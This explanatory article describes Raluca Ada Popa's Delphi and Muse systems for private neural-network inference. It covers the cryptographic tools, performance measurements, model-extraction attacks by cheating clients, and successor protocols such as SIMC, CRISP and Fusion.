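# Raluca Ada Popa's research on private neural network inference: Delphi and Muse

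## What private inference is and the cryptography it uses

Private inference uses cryptography to compute a model's prediction when a client holds the input, a server holds the model, and neither wants to hand over what it has. The client gets the prediction without learning the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a neural network computes, and the server does not learn the input. Papers also call this secure inference. Raluca Ada Popa's group at the University of California, Berkeley built two systems for it: Delphi (2020), which assumes that both sides follow the protocol, and Muse (2021), which assumes that the client may cheat.

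Poddar, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Visor* how the Kuna home monitoring service sends video from users' homes to the cloud, analyses it there and alerts the user when something moves in an area of interest. The company therefore receives footage of the inside of people's houses. If it installed its neural network on every camera instead, the footage would stay at home, but any customer with enough skill could copy the weights off the device. Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2020) motivate *Delphi* with this dilemma, observing that prediction services at the time gave up either the user's privacy or the company's. In the slides for their conference talk, which use home and baby monitors as examples, they add that weights on a customer's device also leak information about the private data used to train the network.

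Private inference is meant to keep the camera owner's video hidden from the company, while the owner gets an answer ("a person is at the door") and learns nothing more about the company's model. Usually, only the model's weights are protected. In protocols where client and server exchange messages at every layer, the client learns the number and types of layers in the network, as Mann, Weinert and colleagues point out in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey of the field.

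Popa is an applied cryptographer and a professor at Berkeley. Her 2026 speaker page at the RSA Conference, a security industry event, lists her as leading security for artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind. She had worked on the same client and server problem before research on it focused mainly on neural networks. In *Machine Learning Classification over Encrypted Data*, Bost, Popa and colleagues (2015) considered a hospital with a model built from patients' records and a woman who wants to know her risk of a disease without revealing her medical profile. Their protocols handled three simpler kinds of classifier (hyperplane decisions, naïve Bayes and decision trees) and took between milliseconds and a few seconds on real medical datasets. General-purpose tools for secure computation ran out of memory on a small classification task, even on a machine with 256 GB. On an artificially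 simplified task, they were about 500 times slower than the specialised protocols were on the full version. Delphi and Muse also use cryptography designed around the specific computation.

Pratyush Mishra is the first author of Delphi, with Ryan Lehmkuhl, Akshayaram Srinivasan, Wenting Zheng and Popa, all then at Berkeley. Lehmkuhl is the first author of Muse, with Mishra, Srinivasan and Popa. By then, Srinivasan was at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in India.

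### Two kinds of layer

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. For a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, the input might be the darkness of each of 784 pixels and the output ten scores, one per digit. The network alternates between two kinds of layer. A linear layer computes weighted sums, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's and b are weights. Convolutions, the standard layers for images, are also linear. A non-linear layer then applies a fixed function to each sum separately. The usual choice is ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without the non-linear layers, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

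On an ordinary processor, weighted sums take nearly all the work and ReLUs take very little. Under cryptography, the ReLUs are the harder part. Several cryptographic schemes handle additions and multiplications easily, but a ReLU requires checking whether a number is negative, which those schemes do poorly. The Delphi slides credit Gazelle, a 2018 system, with the idea of using a different cryptographic tool for each kind of layer.

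### The tools

**Additive secret sharing** splits a number into two random-looking parts that reveal it only when added together. For example, if all arithmetic wraps round at 100, the number 7 can be shared by giving the client a random number, say 61, and the server 46, since 61 + 46 = 107, which wraps to 7. Either share alone could belong to any number. The two parties can still compute on their shares. To multiply the secret by 3, each multiplies its own share by 3 without sending the other a message. This gives 83 and 38 after wrapping, which add up to 121, which wraps to 21.

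The same method fails for a ReLU. Suppose the numbers from 50 to 99 represent negative numbers, so 61 means −39. If each party applied the ReLU to its own share, the client's 61 would become 0 and the server's 46 would stay 46. These add up to 46, but the right answer is 7. Whether the secret is positive depends on both shares, and neither party is allowed to see both.

In private inference, the multipliers in a linear layer are the server's secret weights, so the client cannot multiply its share by them. **Linearly homomorphic encryption** solves this by letting the server add encrypted values without decrypting them: Enc(x) + Enc(y) = Enc(x + y). Through repeated addition, the server can also multiply an encrypted value by a number it knows, and so compute any weighted sum. Suppose the client holds 4 and the server's weight is 3. The client sends Enc(4). The server computes an encryption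 of 3 × 4, adds a random 50 while the result is still encrypted, and sends it back. The client decrypts 62 but cannot work out the product because it doesn't know the random 50. If the server keeps −50, the two parties hold shares of the product, 12, and can use them in the next layer.

Fully homomorphic encryption, first constructed by Craig Gentry in 2009, supports both addition and multiplication of encrypted values. In principle, it could run a whole network without the client's help during the computation. But its ciphertexts contain a little random noise that grows with every operation, and decryption gives wrong answers once the noise passes a limit. The procedure that resets the noise is slow. A scheme can avoid this procedure by fixing the number of operations in advance, which suits shallow networks better than deep ones.

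The usual tool for the ReLU is a **garbled circuit**, an encoded logic circuit that one party can evaluate without seeing the values inside it. Andrew Yao introduced the technique in the 1980s. One party, say the server, writes the function as a circuit of AND and XOR gates on bits. For every wire, it picks two random strings, called labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For every gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each pair of input labels. The client receives one label per input wire and can decrypt exactly one output label at each gate, continuing until it reaches the circuit's output. At an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, for instance, it gets the label for 0 but sees only a random string. A circuit for the ReLU adds the two parties' shares, uses the sign bit to select either the number or zero, and masks the result so that the output is again a pair of shares.

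The client gets the labels for its own input bits through **oblivious transfer**, in which the server offers two strings and the client receives the one it picks. The server does not learn which string the client picked, and the client learns nothing about the other. For an input bit of 1, the client receives only the label for 1. This hides the client's bits from the server and prevents the client from getting both labels for each wire, which would let it run the circuit on many inputs and learn more than it should. Each transfer needs comparatively slow public-key cryptography if done from scratch, but a technique called extension produces a very large number of transfers from a small fixed number, using much faster operations.

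**Beaver triples** serve to multiply two numbers when both are secret-shared. A triple is three random numbers a, b and c with c = ab, which the parties also hold only as shares. To multiply x and y, the parties reveal d = x − a and e = y − b. These are safe to reveal because a and b are random and nobody knows them. Then

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e,

and each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, with one of them adding the last term. With x = 6, y = 7 and the triple (2, 3, 6), both d and e equal 4, and the formula gives 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42. The parties must throw each triple away after one use. If they masked x and later x′ with the same a, anyone could subtract the two revealed values and read off x − x′.

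The difference in traffic between garbled circuits and secret sharing shaped Delphi. Mann and colleagues put the traffic for a garbled circuit with the standard optimisations at 2κ bits per AND gate, where κ is the security level (usually 128, which gives 256 bits), and at zero per XOR gate. A ReLU on a 32-bit number needs about 31 AND gates to replace a negative number with zero, or around 8,000 bits, before counting the addition that joins the shares. To multiply two shared 32-bit numbers, each party sends only 64 bits once the triple exists. This makes it attractive to replace the ReLU with a quadratic activation, a degree-two polynomial, because squaring a number takes one multiplication. Garbled circuits have an advantage on slow connections, since the number of back-and-forth rounds stays the same however deep the circuit is, while secret sharing needs a round for each successive layer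 of multiplications.

### Work before the input arrives

Much of this work does not depend on the client's input. Many protocols therefore have a preprocessing phase, which happens before the input is known, and an online phase, which happens afterwards while the client waits. During preprocessing, the parties can make Beaver triples and the server can garble its circuits.

Splitting the work into offline and online phases shortens the wait for a prediction, but the total work stays the same or increases. Mann and colleagues note that the split suits parties with a long-standing relationship and occasional requests, since they can do the offline work in idle time. A home camera on a quiet street fits that description. When new clients keep arriving with requests ready, or a camera needs a prediction on every frame, there is no idle time, so the relevant figure is the total for both phases.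 Published speeds for private inference often cover only the online phase, so readers have to check which phase a number describes.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by lying about its shares, sending malformed ciphertexts or stopping halfway. Most research on private inference, including Popa's 2015 paper, assumes that both parties are semi-honest.

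Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on security proofs, calls the semi-honest adversary a very weak model. It doesn't cover a party that merely chooses its random numbers non-randomly, which is enough to break security completely in some natural protocols. He still finds the model useful because it rules out accidental leaks and is often a first step towards something stronger. Ruling out accidental leaks may suffice for parties who basically trust each other and want no record of their data on the other's machines. That might describe two hospitals, but it is a worse fit for a camera company and its anonymous customers. Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Muse*, arguing that clients are many, have varying incentives and can behave arbitrarily.

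Muse therefore assumes a malicious client and a semi-honest server. Mann and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to clients being more numerous, less regulated and less well protected than service providers. Trusting the server to follow the protocol is reasonable when it belongs to a company with a reputation to lose, but it leaves the user exposed if an intruder takes over the server and changes what it sends. Protocols that protect against cheating by both sides exist, but they have more overhead than Muse, which in turn has more than protocols that assume both sides are semi-honest.

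### Proof by simulation

Proving that a protocol is private requires a definition of privacy that accounts for what each party already knows. For example, the client may already have a fair idea of what the model does. Cryptographers therefore compare the real protocol with an ideal world in which the parties give their inputs to a fully trusted third party, which returns only the prediction. The protocol is private if no party learns anything from it that they could not have learned in the ideal world.

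Lindell makes this exact for semi-honest parties through the notion of a view: everything a party has in front of it during the protocol, meaning its own input, its random choices and all the messages it received. Write x for the client's input, M for the server's model and M(x) for the prediction. The proof must exhibit two efficient algorithms, called simulators, such that

S_client(x, M(x)) ≈ the client's view, and S_server(M) ≈ the server's view,

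where ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart except with negligible probability. The client's simulator never receives M. If it can nevertheless produce a convincing transcript of the whole conversation, then the conversation cannot have taught the client anything about M beyond what M(x) gives away.

The small multiplication above shows how such a proof works. The server received Enc(4). Its simulator does not have the 4, so it encrypts a 0 instead. A server that could tell the two ciphertexts apart would have broken the encryption scheme, which the proof assumes is impossible. The client received 62, which the server's random mask made uniformly random, so the client's simulator draws a random number. It cannot do the same for the protocol's last message, in which the server sends its share of the final result, because the two shares must add up to the true prediction, M(x).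 The simulator has M(x), so it subtracts the client's share to find the server's.

This argument needs an extra step when the client is malicious. A semi-honest client uses the input it was given, so the correct output is fixed from the start. A malicious client can switch to another input halfway through, so the simulator must first determine from the client's messages which input it is effectively using, then obtain the matching prediction from the ideal world. Delphi is proved secure against a semi-honest client, and Muse against a malicious one.

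Neither kind of proof covers what the predictions reveal, because the client receives them in the ideal world too. A client that makes enough queries may be able to reconstruct the weights from the answers (model extraction), or find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Mann and colleagues regard this as inherent in selling predictions, whatever cryptography is used. They mention limiting the number of queries or revealing less in each answer as remedies, but most work on private inference attempts neither.

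## Delphi: private inference when both sides follow the protocol

Delphi builds on Gazelle and moves its slowest work to before the client's input arrives. *Gazelle* (2018) combined homomorphic encryption for the linear layers with garbled circuits for the ReLUs, which made it 20 to 30 times faster than earlier two-party systems. *NASS* (2020) reports that one prediction on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, took more than 500 seconds with an earlier protocol and less than 13 with Gazelle on the same network.

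In Gazelle, the client encrypts its input x and sends Enc(x). The server holds the layer's weights M, computes Enc(Mx + s) with a random s, and returns the result. The client decrypts it, which leaves the two parties with shares of Mx, and a garbled circuit applies the ReLU. The client then encrypts the next layer's input and the cycle repeats. Every linear layer therefore needs homomorphic encryption while the client waits. According to the Delphi slides, each prediction with Gazelle takes about 82 seconds and 600 MB on ResNet-32, a network with 31 convolutional layers.

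### Moving the encryption ahead of the input

The server has its weights before any input arrives. Because the layer is linear, Mx = M(x − r) + Mr for any r. If the client picks r in advance, the parties can compute Mr under encryption during preprocessing, leaving only M(x − r) for the online phase.

For each linear layer, the preprocessing phase has three steps:

1. The client picks a random r and sends Enc(r).
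2. The server picks a random s, computes Enc(Mr − s) and sends it back.
3. The client decrypts this and stores Mr − s as its share.

The online phase has two:

1. The client sends x − r.
2. The server computes its own share, M(x − r) + s.

The shares add up to the right answer, since (Mr − s) + (M(x − r) + s) = Mx.

For example, suppose all arithmetic wraps round at 97, the weights are M = (2, 4) and the input will be x = (5, 3), so the answer should be 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 22. During preprocessing, the client picks r = (60, 20) and the server picks s = 11. The client ends up with 2 × 60 + 4 × 20 − 11 = 189, which wraps to 92. Once the client has its input, it sends x − r = (−55, −17), which wraps to (42, 80). The server computes 2 × 42 + 4 × 80 + 11 = 415, which wraps to 27. The shares 92 and 27 add to 119, which wraps to 22.

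The server sees only (42, 80) and the client sees only 92. Because of the random masks, neither view reveals anything useful on its own. As with Beaver triples, the parties can use the masks only once, so each prediction needs fresh preprocessing.

In the online phase, the server now multiplies ordinary numbers instead of ciphertexts, so it can use a graphics processor (GPU). According to the slides, this change alone cuts the wait for ResNet-32 from about 82 seconds to about 13, and the traffic from over 600 MB to about 350 MB.

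### Two ways to compute an activation

Most of the remaining wait comes from the ReLUs. During preprocessing, the server sends the client a garbled circuit for each one. The client already has its share, Mr − s, and the random mask r′ for the next layer, so it can obtain the labels for both through oblivious transfer before it has an input. Online, the server sends the labels for its own share. The client evaluates the circuit, which adds the shares, applies the ReLU and subtracts r′. The client then returns the output labels, which the server decodes to get ReLU(Mx) − r′.

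The server now holds the next layer's input minus the client's mask, as it did at the start of the first layer. In the example, 22 counts as positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If r′ is 70, the server receives 22 − 70 = −48, which wraps to 49.

For a quadratic activation, the parties multiply their shared numbers using a Beaver triple from the preprocessing phase. Mishra and colleagues measured the online cost of both methods:

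| Activation | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.3 µs | 2.048 kB |
| Quadratic | 0.03 µs | 0.008 kB |

A quadratic activation is thus more than 2,800 times faster and needs 256 times less traffic. But a network designed for ReLUs may become much less accurate with quadratics, and standard training methods work poorly with them.

### Choosing which ReLUs to replace

Delphi therefore includes a planner, which the server runs before offering predictions. The server gives the planner an all-ReLU network and a minimum accuracy, and the planner searches for a hybrid network that meets this minimum with as many quadratic activations as possible.

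Swapping the activations abruptly can make training fail, so the planner does it gradually. A layer starts with only its ReLU, and training mixes in a growing share of the quadratic until it fully replaces the ReLU. The planner also clips gradients, the values used to adjust the network's weights, so that one very large value cannot disrupt training.

The placement of the quadratics matters as well as their number. The planner searches the possible placements with an adapted form of population-based training, a method that trains many candidate networks side by side and repeatedly replaces weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones. A candidate's score combines its accuracy with the proportion of its activations that are quadratic, so a slightly less accurate network can score higher if it needs far fewer resources to run. The instructions for Delphi's published code give the example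 of a small CIFAR-10 network with seven activation layers. The user first asks the planner to replace all seven, then tries a lower number if the accuracy is unsatisfactory.

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the most efficient ResNet-32 that the planner found lost less than 2% in accuracy compared with the all-ReLU version, which scored about 68%. To check whether the replaced ReLUs had been useful, the Delphi team also tried removing them without a substitute. Accuracy fell by more than 10%, so the quadratics preserve much of the accuracy that would otherwise be lost. In *CryptoNite*, Garimella, Jha and colleagues (2021) compare private inference methods and report some loss of accuracy for Delphi on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

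### The 22-fold speedup

With the planned network, Delphi's online phase on ResNet-32 takes 3.8 seconds and 60 MB. Compared with Gazelle's 82 seconds, this is the 22-fold improvement in the paper's abstract. It combines two changes:

| Protocol | Network | Online time | Online traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazelle | all ReLU | about 82 s | about 600 MB |
| Delphi | all ReLU | about 13 s | about 350 MB |
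| Delphi | planned hybrid | 3.8 s | 60 MB |

On the same network, Delphi's protocol is about six times faster than Gazelle's. Switching to a different, slightly less accurate network makes it another three or four times faster. This second gain requires retraining the model, so a company that wants to keep its existing network should expect only the sixfold improvement.

The Gazelle figure is also an estimate. Mishra and colleagues reimplemented Gazelle's parts, measured them and added up the results. This makes the two protocols easier to compare fairly, but the total is less certain than a measurement of one complete run.

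The largest qualification is that 22-fold describes only the online phase.

### What one prediction costs in total

Garimella and colleagues ran Delphi's code on an all-ReLU ResNet-32 and measured both phases. For a single prediction on a 32-by-32-pixel image, the online phase took 9.4 seconds, close to the figure in the slides, but preprocessing took 115.2 seconds and left 5.3 GB of garbled circuits on the client's device. A device with 8 GB free could therefore prepare for only one prediction at a time, even if it had time to prepare more.

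In *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference*, Garimella, Ghodsi and colleagues (2022) measured private inference again with a more realistic client, a low-power Intel Atom processor with 2 GB of memory. Earlier work had run the client's side on server hardware. Their main test was ResNet-18, which has fewer layers than ResNet-32 but about twenty times as many weights, on the 64-by-64-pixel images of TinyImageNet. One prediction took 2,052 seconds, or about 34 minutes, and needed 41 GB of storage on the client. Preprocessing took 88% of that time, but even the online phase took four minutes, mostly because the small processor had to evaluate the garbled circuits.

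They then used these measurements to simulate a day of requests, giving the client a generous 128 GB of storage. With one request every two hours, preprocessing already began to add to the wait. At one every 70 minutes, requests started to queue. At one every half hour, each request had to wait for the requests ahead of it and then for its own full preprocessing and online phases. A home camera that sends an image whenever someone walks past could easily exceed that rate.

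Each ReLU the planner removes saves a garbled circuit and the storage it would need, but the linear layers stay the same size, so they need as much homomorphic encryption as before. In *CryptoNite*, that encryption accounts for over 90% of the preprocessing time.

Later changes to the protocol have reduced its storage and running time. Garimella and colleagues let the client garble the circuits and the server store and evaluate them, which cuts the client's storage for ResNet-18 from 41 GB to 8 GB and the time to evaluate the circuits from 200 seconds to 11. They also processed all the layers at once during preprocessing, which cut the homomorphic encryption from almost 18 minutes to under two and a half. This is possible because Delphi's random masks make the layers independent at that stage, whereas Gazelle must finish the first layer before it can encrypt the second layer's input. Together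 with a better division of wireless capacity between uploads and downloads, these changes made private inference 1.8 times faster overall, but a prediction still takes many minutes if its preprocessing has not been done in advance.

### Replacing every ReLU

Because quadratics take so little computation, Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021) tried replacing all the ReLUs with polynomials to avoid garbled circuits entirely, but found in *Sisyphus* that this failed in deep networks. Without rescaling between layers, repeated squaring turns 3 into 9, then 81, then 6,561, whereas a ReLU never increases a number's magnitude. In a deep network of polynomials, a few values drift outside the range where the polynomial behaves well, and the next layers magnify them until the computation overflows or the prediction becomes useless. *Sisyphus* calls these values escaping activations.

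They tried training a quadratic network one layer at a time to imitate a working ReLU network. This worked for networks of up to 11 layers, though often with a large loss of accuracy. For deeper networks, they also had to rescale the values entering each activation, using the smallest and largest values seen. That made training stable, but at prediction time the network relied on stored estimates of those limits, and values went out of range again. ResNet-32's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 67.8% to 19.9%, and ResNet-18's from 74.4% to 65.2%. Computing the true maximum would prevent this, but it requires the same kind of comparison as a ReLU, which the quadratics were supposed to avoid.

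These results support Delphi's decision to keep some ReLUs. However, *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues, 2023) later got much better results with degree-four polynomials. Its training method adds a penalty that is tiny while a value stays within the chosen range and rises steeply once it leaves. The method also clips any value outside the range during training, so that training doesn't fail before the network learns to keep values inside it. With every ReLU replaced, ResNet-32 reached 67.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 68.4% with ReLUs. ResNet-50, a much larger network, reached 77.7% on the full ImageNet dataset, compared with 80.8%.

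Higher-degree polynomials normally need several rounds of messages, but Diaa and colleagues compute them in one. If the parties hold shares a and b of a number, its square is a² + 2ab + b², and higher powers expand in the same way. Each party computes the powers of its own share, and a single round of multiplications combines them. On large networks, their system was 3 to 110 times faster than the alternatives they tested, but these figures again cover only the online phase. Their implementation also assumes that a third party supplies the Beaver triples. Replacing every ReLU removes the gigabytes of garbled circuits, but a two-party system still has to generate triples and prepare its linear layers.

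### What the security proof covers

Mishra and colleagues' simulation proof assumes semi-honest parties and treats the network's architecture as public, including which activations are quadratic. The choice of quadratic activations reveals a little about the training data, because the planner made it by testing each candidate's accuracy. The leak is at most one bit per activation layer (ReLU or quadratic), or 31 bits for ResNet-32. The proof covers the protocol but not the software, which its developers describe as an academic prototype that has not had a careful security review and is not ready for production use.

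Like most cryptographic proofs, Delphi's assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. Its homomorphic encryption relies on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic structure that speeds up computation. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm makes some structured lattices easier to break than unstructured ones of similar size, but only when the ring degree, a measure of the size of each structured block, is extremely large.

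The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the findings. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the attack as covering some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two standard structured-lattice problems. CIRG concludes that the attack is far from practical against the current US post-quantum encryption and signature standards, since even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems.

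CIRG does not discuss homomorphic encryption, and its resource estimates do not carry over directly because the attack's advantage grows with the ring degree, and homomorphic encryption generally uses larger degrees than the 256 in those standards. The assessment therefore does not show that Delphi's encryption is broken or establish how much security it has left against a future quantum computer. The server receives both Enc(r) and x − r. If it kept them and the encryption were broken years later, it could recover r and add it to x − r to find the client's input, x.

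## Muse: private inference when the client may cheat

Delphi assumes that both the server and the client follow the protocol, while Muse assumes this only of the server. Lehmkuhl and colleagues point out that a company has a reputation to lose, whereas its many clients can easily stay anonymous. Earlier protocols that withstood cheating clients were general-purpose and slow.

### Cancelling a ReLU

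In an ordinary prediction service, the client sees only its inputs and the predictions. The ReLUs make it hard to recover the weights from these, because they turn every negative number into zero. In a protocol based on secret sharing, the client also takes part in every layer and holds a share of each intermediate result. If the client adds 10 to its share, the secret also increases by 10. The server cannot detect this, because its own share stays the same and the client's share looks random either way.

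Take a layer with weights (2, 4) and the input (−5, 1). The weighted sum is −6, so an honest ReLU gives 0. A cheating client does the following:

1. It adds 10 to its share of the sum, which turns −6 into 4.
2. It runs the ReLU as usual, which leaves 4 unchanged because it is positive.
3. It subtracts 10 from its share of the result, which restores −6.

The number has now passed through the layer as if there were no ReLU. In Delphi, the client can set this up during preprocessing by using oblivious transfer to get the labels for its share plus 10 and for its next mask plus 10. The garbled circuit then adds the first 10 before the ReLU and subtracts the second 10 afterwards.

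Without the ReLU, each answer is a linear equation in the weights. From the query above, the client learns that −5w₁ + w₂ = −6. A second query with the input (1, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ = 6, so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 4. In a deeper network, cancelling every ReLU would reveal only the combined effect of all the layers. But the client can also shift a value at a layer of its choice and leave the shift in place. If it adds 1 to one of the numbers entering the last layer, each output score changes by the weight connecting that number to that score.

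Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that their attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack of the time, which used only inputs and predictions. It also recovers the exact weights, which the black-box attack only approximates. The number of queries depends on how many weights the network has, not on its depth, and the attack worked on networks 100 times deeper than the black-box attack had handled. It applies to a family of protocols that includes Gazelle and Delphi. The attack is consistent with Delphi's proof, which doesn't cover a client that lies about its shares.

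A dishonest client can manipulate the model's output as well as steal its weights. *RobPI* (2026) describes an attack on semi-honest protocols that does this with a small number of queries. Muse does not address this problem. The defence *RobPI* proposes, which includes training the network with added noise, cut the attack's success rate by about 92%.

### Tags and conditional labels

During preprocessing, Muse has to make sure that the client uses the share it was given and gets circuit labels for that share only.

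It does the first with an authentication tag, a short check value that exposes any change to the data it covers. The server picks a secret key Δ and a fresh secret number K for each share. The tag for a share c is K + Δ·c. In the Delphi example, where arithmetic wraps around at 97, the client's share was 92. If Δ is 7 and K is 15, the tag is 15 + 7 × 92 = 659, which wraps to 77. The client gets 92 and 77 but cannot work out Δ or K from them.

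Suppose the client wants to add 10 to its share, which gives 102, or 5 modulo 97. The matching tag would be 15 + 7 × 5 = 50. To get from 77 to 50, the client would have to add 10 × Δ, but it doesn't know Δ and can only guess, with a 1 in 97 chance of being right. With a 44-bit modulus, which later protocols use, the chance is around one in ten trillion.

Tags alone don't stop the attack, because oblivious transfer lets the client pick any labels. A client with a correctly tagged share of 92 could still request the labels for 5. Muse replaces this step with **conditional disclosure of secrets**, a protocol that releases the labels only if the client's choice matches its tagged share.

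The server must not see the share, so the two parties run the check on secret-shared values. In a simple version, they compute the difference between the client's choice and its tagged share, multiply it by a random number that the client doesn't know, and add the result to the label. If the difference is zero, the client gets the label unchanged. Otherwise, it gets a random value that is useless for evaluating the circuit.

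Multiplying secret-shared numbers uses up Beaver triples, which a cheating client could also try to corrupt. Generating triples that are safe from this is slow, but Muse's method does it 8 to 12.5 times faster than earlier techniques.

After preprocessing, the client has few ways to cheat. It holds the labels for only one input to each garbled circuit and cannot guess any others, so it can return only the correct output or something the server will recognise as invalid. Its first online message, x − r, needs no check, because any number it sends corresponds to some input, and the client is free to choose its input. Muse's online phase is therefore almost the same as Delphi's.

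### What the protection costs

Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared Muse with Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol that withstands malicious parties, and with Delphi. The first two rows below come from the paper's abstract and the third from the talk, which used a small CIFAR-10 network:

| Muse compared with | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier protocols that resist malicious clients | 13.4–21 times faster | 2–3.6 times less |
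| The equivalent semi-honest protocol, online phase | 1.7–2.2 times slower | 1.4 times more |
| Delphi, preprocessing phase | about 2.2 times slower | about 20 times more |

Muse's main overhead is therefore preprocessing traffic. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that Muse requires at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi. The talk's figures support this for communication but not for running time.

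Almost 99% of the traffic comes from the non-linear layers. According to Xu and colleagues, each ReLU needs 190κλ + 232κ² bits on top of the garbled circuit itself, where κ is the length of the numbers in bits and λ is the security level. With the common values κ = 44 and λ = 128, that is about 190 kilobytes per ReLU. The CIFAR-10 network from the talk has about 173,000 ReLUs, according to *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), so classifying one 32-by-32-pixel image would take roughly 33 GB.

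The published code is a research prototype. Its developers warn that several components needed for full security are incomplete, although they say this does not affect the benchmarks.

### SIMC and its successors

*SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses the garbled circuit's output labels to produce the tags. As a result, it needs 23 to 29 times less traffic than Muse and makes inference up to 11.4 times faster.

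Suppose the number is 5, or 101 in binary, and the server's key is 7. The server picks a random number for each bit, say 20, 31 and 4 for the bits worth 1, 2 and 4. For each bit, it encrypts the random number under the label for 0, and the random number plus 7 under the label for 1. The client holds one label per bit, so it can open one value from each pair. It gets 27, 31 and 11, which add up to 133 when weighted by 1, 2 and 4. The server's random numbers, weighted the same way, add up to 98. The difference is 35, or 7 × 5, which is the tag. The parties now hold shares of the tag, and the client has learned neither the 5 nor the 7.

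SIMC makes such tags for both the input and the output of the ReLU. The server can then compare them with the tags from the linear layers. If any don't match, the server withholds its final share and the client gets no prediction.

A version called SIMC++ moves most of the work into preprocessing. Its online phase is only as efficient as Muse's, so it improves on Muse entirely in the work done before the input arrives. Chandran and colleagues also report that SIMC outperformed the leading semi-honest system of the time, so protecting against malicious clients did not have to make inference slower than it already was.

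SIMC 2.0 shrinks the garbled circuit by about two thirds. Since ReLU(t) equals t multiplied by 1 or 0 depending on the sign of t, the circuit computes only the sign, and a more efficient protocol does the multiplication. Xu and colleagues also reorganised the encrypted arithmetic in the linear layers, making it up to 17.4 times faster. On standard image networks, the whole system ran 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC.

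*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) replaces garbled circuits with **function secret sharing**, which splits a function into two keys. Neither key reveals the function, but when both parties apply their keys to the same public input, they get shares of the answer. For a ReLU, the parties reveal the sum of its input and a random mask, and the keys account for the mask. This needs one round of messages and 64 bits of traffic for a 32-bit number.

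CRISP also saves work in the linear layers. SIMC runs its encrypted arithmetic twice, once for the values and once for the tags. CRISP uses an encryption scheme for complex numbers and puts the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part, so one multiplication handles both. Fang and colleagues measured these costs on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network:

| | SIMC | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
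| Preprocessing time | 32.8 s | 16.4 s |
| Preprocessing traffic | 4,063 MB | 78 MB |
| Online time | 34.5 s | 22.4 s |
| Online traffic | 2,244 MB | 136 MB |

Accuracy barely changed, at 81.56% compared with 81.61% without encryption. However, CRISP depends on someone generating the keys correctly. Fang and colleagues suggest using a semi-trusted dealer, a trusted third party or a separate two-party protocol that resists cheating. A company and a customer with no third party they trust would have to use the two-party protocol and accept its overhead.

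They also found a way in which SIMC can leak. Each label in SIMC includes a pointer bit that indicates which of two ciphertexts the client should open. This is safe as long as every circuit gets fresh labels, but some optimised garbled circuits are reusable and keep the same labels for several inputs. The client can then link pointer bits to actual values, learn what enters and leaves each ReLU, and again find the weights by solving linear equations. In a test on one layer, the mean squared error of the recovered weights stayed below 0.0001. SIMC's proof still holds because it covers only the basic protocol, but a developer who added this optimisation to save time would lose the protection.

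### Language models

Muse, SIMC and CRISP all target convolutional networks for images. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) extended malicious security to language models with Mosformer. Mosformer's online speed matches or beats that of leading semi-honest systems on BERT and GPT-2, which are early models and small by current standards.

Private inference on larger models remains very slow even without protection against cheating. Chen and colleagues cite a semi-honest system that needs 13.87 minutes and 5.64 GB of traffic to generate one token, roughly a short word, with the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, finds that most tests of cryptographic inference still stop at BERT-sized models.

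One way to reduce this overhead is to let the client see the intermediate values, shuffled to hide which is which, and compute the non-linear functions on its own machine. This makes inference tens of times faster. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) shows that a client can line up the differently shuffled values from several queries, even without knowing the original order, and then solve a linear system for the weights. The attack extracted close approximations of the weights of two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, with about a dollar's worth of queries.

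### When the server cheats

A company could also cheat by advertising an accurate model and running a worse one that costs less to run. Muse would not detect this, because the protocol works equally well with any weights.

*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) lets the client catch such a server. The client sends several copies of each real input, mixed in random order with public samples whose correct answers it already knows. A poor model gets too many of the public samples wrong. To tamper with a real query undetected, a server has to give the same wrong answer to every copy without changing its answer to any public sample, and it cannot tell which inputs are which. With three copies of one input among seven public samples, a server that picks three positions at random has a 1 in 120 chance of picking the three copies.

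Fusion needs no extra cryptography, so it can run on top of an existing semi-honest protocol. It was 48 times faster than LevioSA, an earlier protocol that resists malicious parties. On ResNet-50, a large image network, it took 8.7 minutes and used about 10 GB of communication over a simulated long-distance connection. The extra samples add little work per query only when the client has a large batch of queries, such as 32 or more. A home camera that needs an answer about one visitor would have to process all the copies and test samples for that single query.

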